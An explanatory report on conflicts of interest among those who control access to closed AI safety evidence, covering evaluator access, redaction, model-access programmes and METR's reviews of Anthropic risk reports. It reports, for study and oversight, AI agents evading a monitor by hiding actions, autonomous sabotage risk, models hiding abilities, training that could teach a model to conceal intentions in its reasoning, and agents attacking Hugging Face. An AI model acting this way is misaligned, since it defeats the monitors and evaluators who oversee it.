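# Conflicts of interest among those who control access to closed AI safety information

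## Who controls closed AI safety information, and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI companies hold much of the evidence about how safe their most advanced systems are: the models themselves, logs of what the models did, test data, incident records, and research drafts that nobody outside has read. All of this is closed safety information. Its gatekeepers are the people and bodies who decide who may see it, what outsiders may examine, and what they may publish. These gatekeepers often stand to gain or lose by what comes out, which is usually called a conflict of interest. The concept is best developed in medicine, which faced the same problem in dealings between doctors and drug companies.

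In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers examine the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision). One researcher came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risk. They found several flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

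OpenAI could decide which details of the flaws in its own safeguards to withhold from the public. It may have used this right fairly, but readers could not check its choices.

### Primary and secondary interests

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, wrote for doctors and medical researchers. He distinguishes two kinds of interest. A primary interest is the purpose that a professional judgement ought to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else that the person judging may want, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest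 in Biomedical Research*).

In 2009, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, restated the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, describing a conflict as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence. On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. Somebody who owns shares in a company and judges its safety has a conflict of interest from the day she starts, even if every decision she makes is right. There is nothing wrong with wanting to be paid, and the committee thought most such secondary interests legitimate. It objected to them only where they outweigh the primary interest.

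Saying that someone has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of being swayed by money, though people often respond by insisting that they never would be. Others can seldom check this, because a professional decision rests on many small judgements and a serious inquiry into motives would pry into private lives. The people themselves may not know whether it is true. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* says unintentional bias is potentially a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased researchers do not notice that their behaviour has changed.

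Another common reply is that people should judge the decision, not the finances of the person who made it. In medicine this fails because most patients cannot assess a prescription, and the experts who can may only be able to do so after it has caused harm. It fails more completely with closed safety information because experts, who can reread a published drug trial, cannot tell whether a company was right to cut a paragraph from a report without seeing that paragraph.

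The committee distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which both duties are primary. A doctor who must choose between keeping a contagious patient's confidentiality and warning the people around him has a conflict of obligation. So does a security engineer who must choose between telling the public about a flaw and keeping it from attackers. If she also owns shares whose price the news would lower, she has a conflict of interest as well, and outsiders cannot tell from her choice whether the shares influenced it.

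### The gatekeepers and their stakes

Company staff have the most direct control. Executives, lawyers, communications teams, security engineers and research managers can each grant or block access. They have a financial stake through their salary and equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the employer), and a damaging finding may reduce the value of that equity. Their reputations can also be at stake, as when a manager who approved a safeguard later has to vet a report that it does not work.

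Foundations, individual donors and companies that fund research decide which questions researchers have the money to study, and sometimes restrict who may know about the work as a condition of funding. A funder may have investments or business ties in the AI industry. It may also be reluctant to pay for evidence against a line of research it has backed for years.

Reviewers judge other people's work, claims or applications. Some assess grant proposals. Others work for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. An evaluator also becomes a gatekeeper once it holds a company's records and must decide what to publish. A reviewer may be an applicant's friend, spouse or former colleague, or may have spent a career on an approach that the applicant thinks is hopeless. That last stake isn't financial, and the reviewer will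 probably see it as knowledge of the field.

Most conflict-of-interest rules focus on money. The Institute of Medicine committee's reason was that money is easier to measure and to regulate fairly than ambition or affection, though not necessarily more corrupting. Some organisations also have rules for personal ties. Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, requires managers to declare a romantic or sexual relationship within their own reporting line within 48 hours.

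Evaluators disagree about which commercial ties are acceptable. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate, but refuses any fee that depends on the result. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies supply. Both policies leave evaluators with some dependence on the companies, because a paid evaluator may want another contract and an unpaid one still needs access.

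Conflicts also differ in severity. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, grades them by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more discretion. The harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how far the consequences reach, and whether anyone independent can review the decision. By these measures, an executive has a severe conflict if they own a large shareholding and can cut any non-public passage from a report without outside review. A junior employee who prepares the files for the same report has a slight conflict, even if she owns some shares.

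### Five decisions at which a stake can act

A gatekeeper's stake can affect admission, the scope of access, redaction, publication, and the renewal of the relationship.

Admission is the choice of who gets access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluation typically happens when a developer opts in to it or commissions it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a complement to its members' internal ones, for use "where appropriate". If the developer decides what is appropriate, it can avoid a hostile evaluator by inviting somebody else, without refusing anyone. Funders and grant reviewers make the same kind of choice when they decide whom to support.

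Scope covers what an admitted outsider may examine, and for how long. In December 2026 Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, publicly complained that OpenAI was not giving Apollo's evaluators the access it had promised and had confined the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) pointed out that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore could not tell where the limit lay. Under the agreement, OpenAI may withhold what it considers unfeasible to share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. These grounds are reasonable but broad, and OpenAI itself decides when they apply.

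Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions, meaning the removal of particular passages from a text that is otherwise published. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This right to explain probably protects readers more than the limit on requests does, because an unfavourable finding will often contain confidential information that OpenAI can ask to have removed.

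METR (2026) stated at the top of its report on its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Such approval is a form of editorial control, the power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes. It goes further than redaction because the company can block the entire text, leaving readers no sign that anything was withheld.

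Renewal of access comes last, but the prospect of it can influence every earlier stage. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry infrastructure and feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

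The public can rarely tell which of these powers a company has kept. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who grant access to non-public information typically use one-off contracts whose terms seldom become public.

### Legitimate secrecy, and what it can hide

There are good reasons to keep some safety information closed, and people who press for more outside scrutiny mostly accept them. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits of AI companies, write that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential.

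The most obvious reason to keep safety information closed is that it could be misused. A report on how a model helped plan a cyberattack may help a reader carry one out. Apollo therefore gives each new project its highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower it must justify doing so.

Security is a related reason to restrict access, because a description of how a company guards its models is useful to someone who wants to steal them. Evaluators also restrict such knowledge among their own staff. METR (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, intended partly to prevent leaks in conversation and partly to limit what any one insider knows.

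Companies also worry that evaluators who work on their premises could carry trade secrets to rivals. Privacy is another concern, because logs can contain users' conversations and an employee who speaks frankly to an investigator may not want to be named in the report.

A single passage can fall under one of these headings and also embarrass the company. In an invented case, an evaluator finds that a developer's model will give instructions for breaking into hospital networks if the user splits the request into four innocent-looking questions. In a two-sentence paragraph of the evaluator's draft report, one sentence lists the four questions and the other says that an employee had reported the trick nine weeks before release and that the company released the model anyway. A manager who owns shares in the company and set the release date reviews the draft and replaces the whole paragraph with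 "removed for security reasons".

His explanation is true but incomplete. Nobody should print the four questions, but he could have cut them and left the nine weeks in. A reader of the published report sees one gap with a plausible label, and she would see the same gap if the paragraph had contained only the four questions and the manager had nothing to hide. She cannot tell which of these happened, even by carefully studying everything the company did publish. The manager may sincerely believe that publishing the nine weeks would help attackers by showing them how slowly the company fixes its faults, and he might be right.

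Some evaluators who have seen the material a company asked them to remove now publish a redaction statement, which says whether that material mattered to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where explicitly noted, none of the participating companies had redacted anything further that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can then learn that a redaction didn't matter to the conclusions without learning what was removed. However, they have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, and the evaluator may want the company to grant it access again.

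### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosure means telling the people who rely on a judgement about the interests of the person making it. Recusal means withdrawing from a particular decision because of a conflict of interest. Divestment means giving up the financial holding that creates the conflict.

Thompson considers disclosure necessary but usually insufficient. People may not know how to interpret what they learn, may have no alternative if they dislike it, and sometimes become more trusting when they should be wary. In the invented case, a note about the manager's shares would give the reader reason to be suspicious, but she still wouldn't learn about the nine weeks.

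Recusal would pass the draft to a colleague who may well own shares too. It can also remove the person best able to do the job. Thompson accepts that the person who discovered a new treatment and holds its patent may have to help design its trial, because the results might not be scientifically valid otherwise. Similarly, a company engineer may be the only one who knows which detail would help an attacker.

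Divestment addresses conflicts that come from owning shares, but banning equity only for safety staff would cut their pay relative to colleagues who build the models, and could drive good researchers out of safety work. Divestment also doesn't address conflicts that come from friendship, reputation or attachment to a research agenda. None of the manager's options addresses the company's own interest in its reputation. The company can't divest itself of that interest, and it can recuse itself from a decision about its own records only by letting an outsider decide.

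## Company programmes that choose which outsiders get access to models

Companies that let outsiders use an unreleased model usually choose those outsiders themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public. The selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

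Glasswing was a programme for defending software, and its members were not tasked with assessing Anthropic. But few people outside it could try Mythos, so Anthropic's choice of members also affected who could check its claims about what the model can do.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It promised members up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation.

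Anthropic stated a more exact criterion in June, when it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic had worked with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before expanding, but it made the estimates and issued the invitations itself.

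Several launch partners had invested in Anthropic. Vucense, a technology site and not a strong source, lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft as Anthropic's three biggest investors, and reports that Anthropic accepted $40 billion from Google and $33 billion from Amazon in April. Nvidia has also taken part in Anthropic's funding rounds. Some partners were also suppliers. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* mentions new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing capacity.

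Members can buy the model from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Once the credits run out, they pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send to Mythos and $125 per million it produces. Google and Amazon were investors, suppliers, resellers and programme members at once. Every other member was at least a prospective customer.

Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the initial group. Nine days after the launch, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that some US government agencies also wanted to join but could not yet do so. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon at the time. In the June announcement, Anthropic said it planned to prioritise safety testers in later expansions, which suggests that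 they hadn't been a priority before. Anthropic did not say in either announcement whom it had turned down, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of its critics applied.

### Security and commercial reasons for the same choices

Anthropic has a good security argument for being selective about who can use Mythos. The model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and it let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anyone with the model could look for more flaws like this. Patching takes time, so the people who maintain important software benefit from having the model before attackers have anything like it. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and said that no developer it knew of had safeguards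 strong enough for a safe general release.

The objection is that Anthropic also gains from its choices. Members who build Mythos into their work may keep paying for it, and investors get a product to sell to their own cloud customers. Exclusivity may also help Anthropic's reputation. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* notes that some people thought the company's caution was at least partly marketing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed to go public in the week of the June expansion, shortly after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. This gives Anthropic a reason to prefer members who will speak well of it.

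The list of members makes it hard to tell which consideration mattered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run a large share of the world's software, so somebody with no stake in Anthropic would probably have chosen them too. A better test would compare two applicants with equally critical software, only one of which did business with Anthropic, but Anthropic hasn't published the information needed to do this. Nothing in its announcements, or in the press reports about them, shows that anyone was given a place because of an investment or refused one because of criticism.

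There is more evidence that security affected decisions. Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling Mythos to everyone. However, US officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and a company short of capacity has less to sell, which makes this evidence less conclusive. The June expansion into water, power and healthcare fits the stated criterion better, because these sectors are very important to public safety and include none of the big investors.

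Anthropic also loosened its confidentiality rules, which reduced its control over what members published. The first agreements restricted what members could share about the flaws they found with Mythos. ITPro reported that by May, Anthropic was letting them tell other companies, government authorities, the public and the media. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the partners had initially asked for confidentiality, and that the company had changed the terms for "maximum defensive impact".

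The US government also influenced who got access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the administration objected to a planned expansion, citing computing capacity and security. Anthropic nevertheless added about twice that number in June. Later that month, the government used an export control directive to suspend all access to the successor model, Mythos 5. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, describes how the Commerce Secretary then cleared Anthropic to restore access for that group. The government that overrode Anthropic's choice of users holds no shares in the company, but it has other interests, because it is feuding with Anthropic and wants to use its model.

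### From invitations to applications

In its April announcement Anthropic suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and public-sector organisations, might eventually be the ideal home for work of this kind. Six months later it expanded an application scheme that it runs itself. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since 6 October 2026, all of which include Mythos models:

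| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised simulated attacks | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Glasswing members move to the highest tier, where Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

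The published requirements are fairly specific. A security firm applying for Red Team Access can show, for example, a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. This leaves Anthropic less discretion than an invitation does, which makes its conflict of interest less severe by Thompson's test. A rejected applicant who holds the right accreditation can at least cite it as evidence of meeting the requirements. But meeting them does not guarantee approval, and an applicant who disagrees with a refusal can only reapply to Anthropic, after seven days. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

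The scheme also covers only cybersecurity. Independent researchers can get Defense Access with a government-issued identity document and use it to look for flaws in other people's software, within the programme's rules. It doesn't help someone who wants to study whether Claude gives dangerous advice about biology.

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. According to CyberScoop, it now has two tiers: Daybreak Blue offers the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker cyber safeguards than usual, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained more specifically to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI restricts the programme to authorised defensive work by qualified businesses and security practitioners. Under its conditions of use, access covers only the organisation and project named in the approval, and members may not pass that access on to customers.

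A separate partner programme lets companies build Daybreak into their products. Firms submit a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. The commercial interest is easier to see here than in Glasswing, because the partners distribute OpenAI's product. OpenAI's page for the programme also includes endorsements, one of them from the internet company Akamai, which says it is "encouraged" by the model's early capabilities.

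Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names CrowdStrike and Cisco among the partners, and both were in Glasswing's first group. OpenAI has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic's business partners, so the overlap is modest evidence that both developers chose these firms for their importance to security. However, large security firms are also attractive customers for both developers.

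### The usual terms for outside testers

People who test a model's safety for its developer work under different terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Anything they produce with an unreleased model is confidential, as are the contract's terms. They may publish for non-commercial research purposes, but only after OpenAI approves the text in writing.

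OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit the grounds on which it may refuse approval. This gives OpenAI full editorial control, though the excerpts do not show that it has ever held back an accurate report that contains no secrets. Several outside reports, including METR's on GPT-5, have appeared after its review.

The contracts' definition of a non-public model affects how long the restriction lasts. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the time the tester wants to publish, and each version is treated separately. If a tester found dangerous behaviour in an early version in March and OpenAI released a later version in June, the tester would still need permission to describe what the early version did, because OpenAI never released that version. Another excerpt lifts most confidentiality duties after two years,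 but keeps them for trade secrets.

OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, either directly or by covering the cost of using the model, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some testers, including METR, decline the offer.

Developers also control how much testers can see and how long they have. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. It says few organisations can do this work securely and well, and that their methods vary in quality. This gives developers a legitimate reason to be selective, but the Forum's members are the same developers who select the assessors. The Forum also wants an accreditation system for assessors, which could move part of the selection outside the companies.

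Testers often get less time and access than they need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers commonly give them days instead of weeks. Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most testers can only send the model questions and read its answers, without examining its internal workings. They may miss a dangerous ability that more time or deeper access would have revealed. Developers have reasons to limit access, because deeper access can expose details of a model's design and supervising testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could probably manage both problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison. Embedded evaluators, who work inside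 a developer, can see considerably more.

Testing the next model takes a new agreement, which a developer need not offer where the law does not require outside testing.

### The safe harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed taking some decisions about outsiders' access away from the companies. They were concerned with people who test models already on sale, usually without an invitation. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research. A researcher who got a chatbot to produce instructions for a crime, in order to show that its safeguards failed, broke the same rule as someone who wanted the instructions. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or explanation, which also stopped the researchers from using those accounts for other work.

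Some companies ran researcher access programmes, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because the companies could favour researchers who shared their values. They reported a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes, while others heard nothing back. They based this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, many of whom had run into such barriers. They acknowledged that the companies may instead have had too few staff to deal with the applications.

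They proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the first, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research, meaning research designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve safety, as long as the researcher followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. Under the second, it would also promise not to suspend the researcher's account for that research. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher testing safeguards looks much like an attacker. Their suggested solutions were to let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise researchers' accounts, or to give suspended researchers an explanation and a transparent way to appeal.

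If a university authorised accounts, the decision would rest with an organisation that does not lose sales when a researcher's findings embarrass the developer. The university could still screen for security by turning away people with no serious research plan. The developer would keep some influence, because it would decide which universities to trust, and some universities may depend on its research grants. The proposal also covered only released models, so it would not have given anyone access to Mythos Preview.

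Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, although some developers paid researchers who found security flaws. All six of its authors had worked on the 2024 paper. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues later wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that clear safe harbours for outside evaluators could increase transparency. That report carried more official weight because California's governor had requested it, but its support was not fully independent. Its lead writer, Rishi Bommasani, and its adviser Percy Liang had also co-written the original proposal.

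Anthropic's verification scheme resembles part of the technical safe harbour. It lets individual researchers do work that the company's safeguards would otherwise block, and Anthropic publishes what applicants need to show. But the scheme covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic decides on the first application and any later one.

### Hiding the tests from the developer

Even when a developer gives a tester access on fair terms, she may have to reveal her tests. Questions she sends through the developer's own service arrive on its computers in readable form. For example, an evaluator might ask a model 200 questions about making poisons, and the developer might later train the model to refuse exactly those 200. The next version would pass the test perfectly but still answer a new question about making poisons. The developer can also train on the test questions by accident, if its logs end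 up in the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models examined.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from developers as much as developers need it from evaluators. It criticises earlier proposals for secure testing because they protected the developer's model but generally let the developer see the tests.

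Contracts can forbid a developer from keeping evaluators' questions. OpenAI, for example, offers some testers "zero-data retention", under which it does not store what they send. Evaluators still have to trust the developer not to break this promise, even by mistake. Privacy for testers also conflicts with monitoring for misuse, for which Anthropic normally requires everyone in its cyber scheme to let it retain their data. A company cannot easily tell whether people are testing its most dangerous models or preparing an attack if it can't see what they ask.

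A secure enclave is a technical way around part of this problem. It is a section of a computer chip that encrypts everything it is working on, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave. Before uploading anything, the developer and the evaluator each check this fingerprint to confirm that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Some of their code may also be secret, so the enclave limits the hidden parts to a list of basic operations that cannot send data out. The evaluator receives overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

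Anthropic and the UK institute tried an early version of this in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took under two hours, but it was only a trial using the old public model GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions. Trask and colleagues reported the first use with both a private model and private questions, in November 2026. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from MLCommons, an industry group that builds tests for AI, and from Singapore's AI safety institute, whose questions covered content that would be harmful in that country.

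Google owned the model and the cloud service that ran the pilot, and 15 of the paper's 30 authors list it as an affiliation. Its role matters for the enclave's protection as well as for how the paper reports the pilot. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from whom the evaluators wanted to hide their questions, so they were relying on the chip manufacturer to be honest. Trusting the manufacturer is still much better than relying on Google's word, and another developer could rent the computer from a company with no stake in the result.

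The developer must still agree to put its model into the enclave, and whichever party launches the enclave can shut the enclave down. An evaluator who cannot see the model needs another way to confirm that it is the same one the public uses.

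## METR's reviews of company risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Testing a model can show what it can do, but not whether its developer has described the risks accurately. To judge that, someone outside the company has to read the developer's argument and the evidence that the public will not see. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began doing this for Anthropic in August 2025. It had started as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and separated from it at the end of 2023.

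In a risk report, a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and sets out its evidence. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says that Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under the safety policy it adopted in February 2026. Anthropic makes a weaker commitment to outside review, promising only to "work towards a practice of" seeking it. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

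### Four criteria for judging a redaction

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first report of this kind. It assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own takes harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the report as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its own policy. They concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

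For an outside review of its sabotage risk report, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full text and the version it meant to publish, and asked the team to comment publicly on the difference. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses four criteria to assess that difference.

Anthropic's cuts were fairly small in scope. They covered how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had got. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred. METR could confirm this, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else was missing.

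The next criterion, justification, is whether the removed text fits the reason the company gives in public. Anthropic said it removed text to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that all of the removed text fell under one reason or the other.

METR then asked whether the cuts reasonably balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in knowing. It thought they did, because publishing the passages would have helped competitors and done little for transparency or safety.

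The last criterion, materiality, is whether a cut matters to METR's disagreements with the report. A company can correctly label a trade secret and be entitled to withhold it even if the report's main conclusion depends on it. METR found two such cuts. One hid an estimate of how much the effective computing power used in training had increased from an earlier model to Claude Opus 4. The other hid details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold this information, but recommended that it summarise what it had removed. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared the information with METR, so readers knew an outsider had seen it, though they still couldn't see it themselves. METR had not been able to verify the computing estimates directly.

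These criteria would help with the invented hospital case, in which a manager replaced a whole paragraph with "removed for security reasons". A reviewer who had seen the paragraph could report that the label was accurate for the four questions, but that the company could have published the sentence about the nine weeks with little harm to security. She could report this without repeating either sentence.

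METR made a similar comment in March 2026, when it reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be a better label. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with fairly little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

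The criteria apply only to text that a company wrote and then removed. Anthropic also gave METR information in private messages that never appeared in any draft, and METR did not review whether the report should have included it. Some of this information changed the review. METR had criticised Anthropic for not explaining why Opus 4.6 refused fewer tasks related to safety research than earlier models, and it dropped the criticism after Anthropic privately explained the cause. Readers learn only that an explanation exists and that it satisfied METR. A company could therefore avoid comments on its redactions by leaving sensitive facts out of the report from the start, unless the reviewer thought to ask about them.

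### Questions about what the company left out

METR tried to deal with this in 2025 with an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm or deny. OpenAI had completed a similar one for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and to say whether it knew of anything else researchers would consider essential that METR had not been told. METR published the list but could not publish the answers.

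In one of its answers, Anthropic initially indicated that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for bad intentions in this reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out, so researchers can no longer rely on it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about the problem.

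This was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself and passed it on. It is also good evidence that outside review can be useful. METR could not have found the mistake by comparing the redacted and unredacted texts, because both contained it.

METR also wanted to check the answers against what employees believed. It got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system. METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. One interview is weak evidence, particularly because employees also have a stake in how the company looks.

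A staff survey raised a similar difficulty in March. Anthropic had concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 thought that better tools would make this possible within three months, but three had originally thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but could not tell how much this mattered without a fuller description of the follow-up.

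### Original and corrected reviews

A reviewer who helps a company correct its report may end up reviewing her own corrections. METR's October 2025 review covered only the last draft it received, after Anthropic had addressed many of METR's comments. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR disclosed this in a footnote.

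In March METR published two reviews, one of the draft it received on 11 February and one of the draft Anthropic revised in response. The first review lists two significant issues and six minor ones that the second does not. METR recommended that people read the first, because it represents the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This is the better practice, because readers can learn little from the corrected version about how carefully Anthropic assesses its own models when nobody corrects it.

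METR agreed with Anthropic in March that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak, and said its confidence was based partly on the model already having been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risk of a model automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic relied on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in the original report, but it agreed because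 of evidence that had appeared since, including the results of its own tests.

The May review is evidence that METR can criticise a company that gives it access. It is weaker evidence that METR could reject a company's main conclusion, since METR accepted that conclusion in October, March and May. The risk may have been low each time, and METR gave independent reasons for thinking so. But these cases can't show what would have happened if METR had thought the risk was high.

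### Who had to approve METR's text

Anthropic read the October 2025 review before METR published it, as their mutual non-disclosure agreement required, and made no changes. METR thought the requirement reasonable given how sensitive the material was. The two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information and would not approve or reject conclusions about safety.

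Anthropic had more formal power over the March review. METR disclosed that the company could veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and its checks led to only one change: METR rephrased a minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wanted future agreements to limit companies to redactions.

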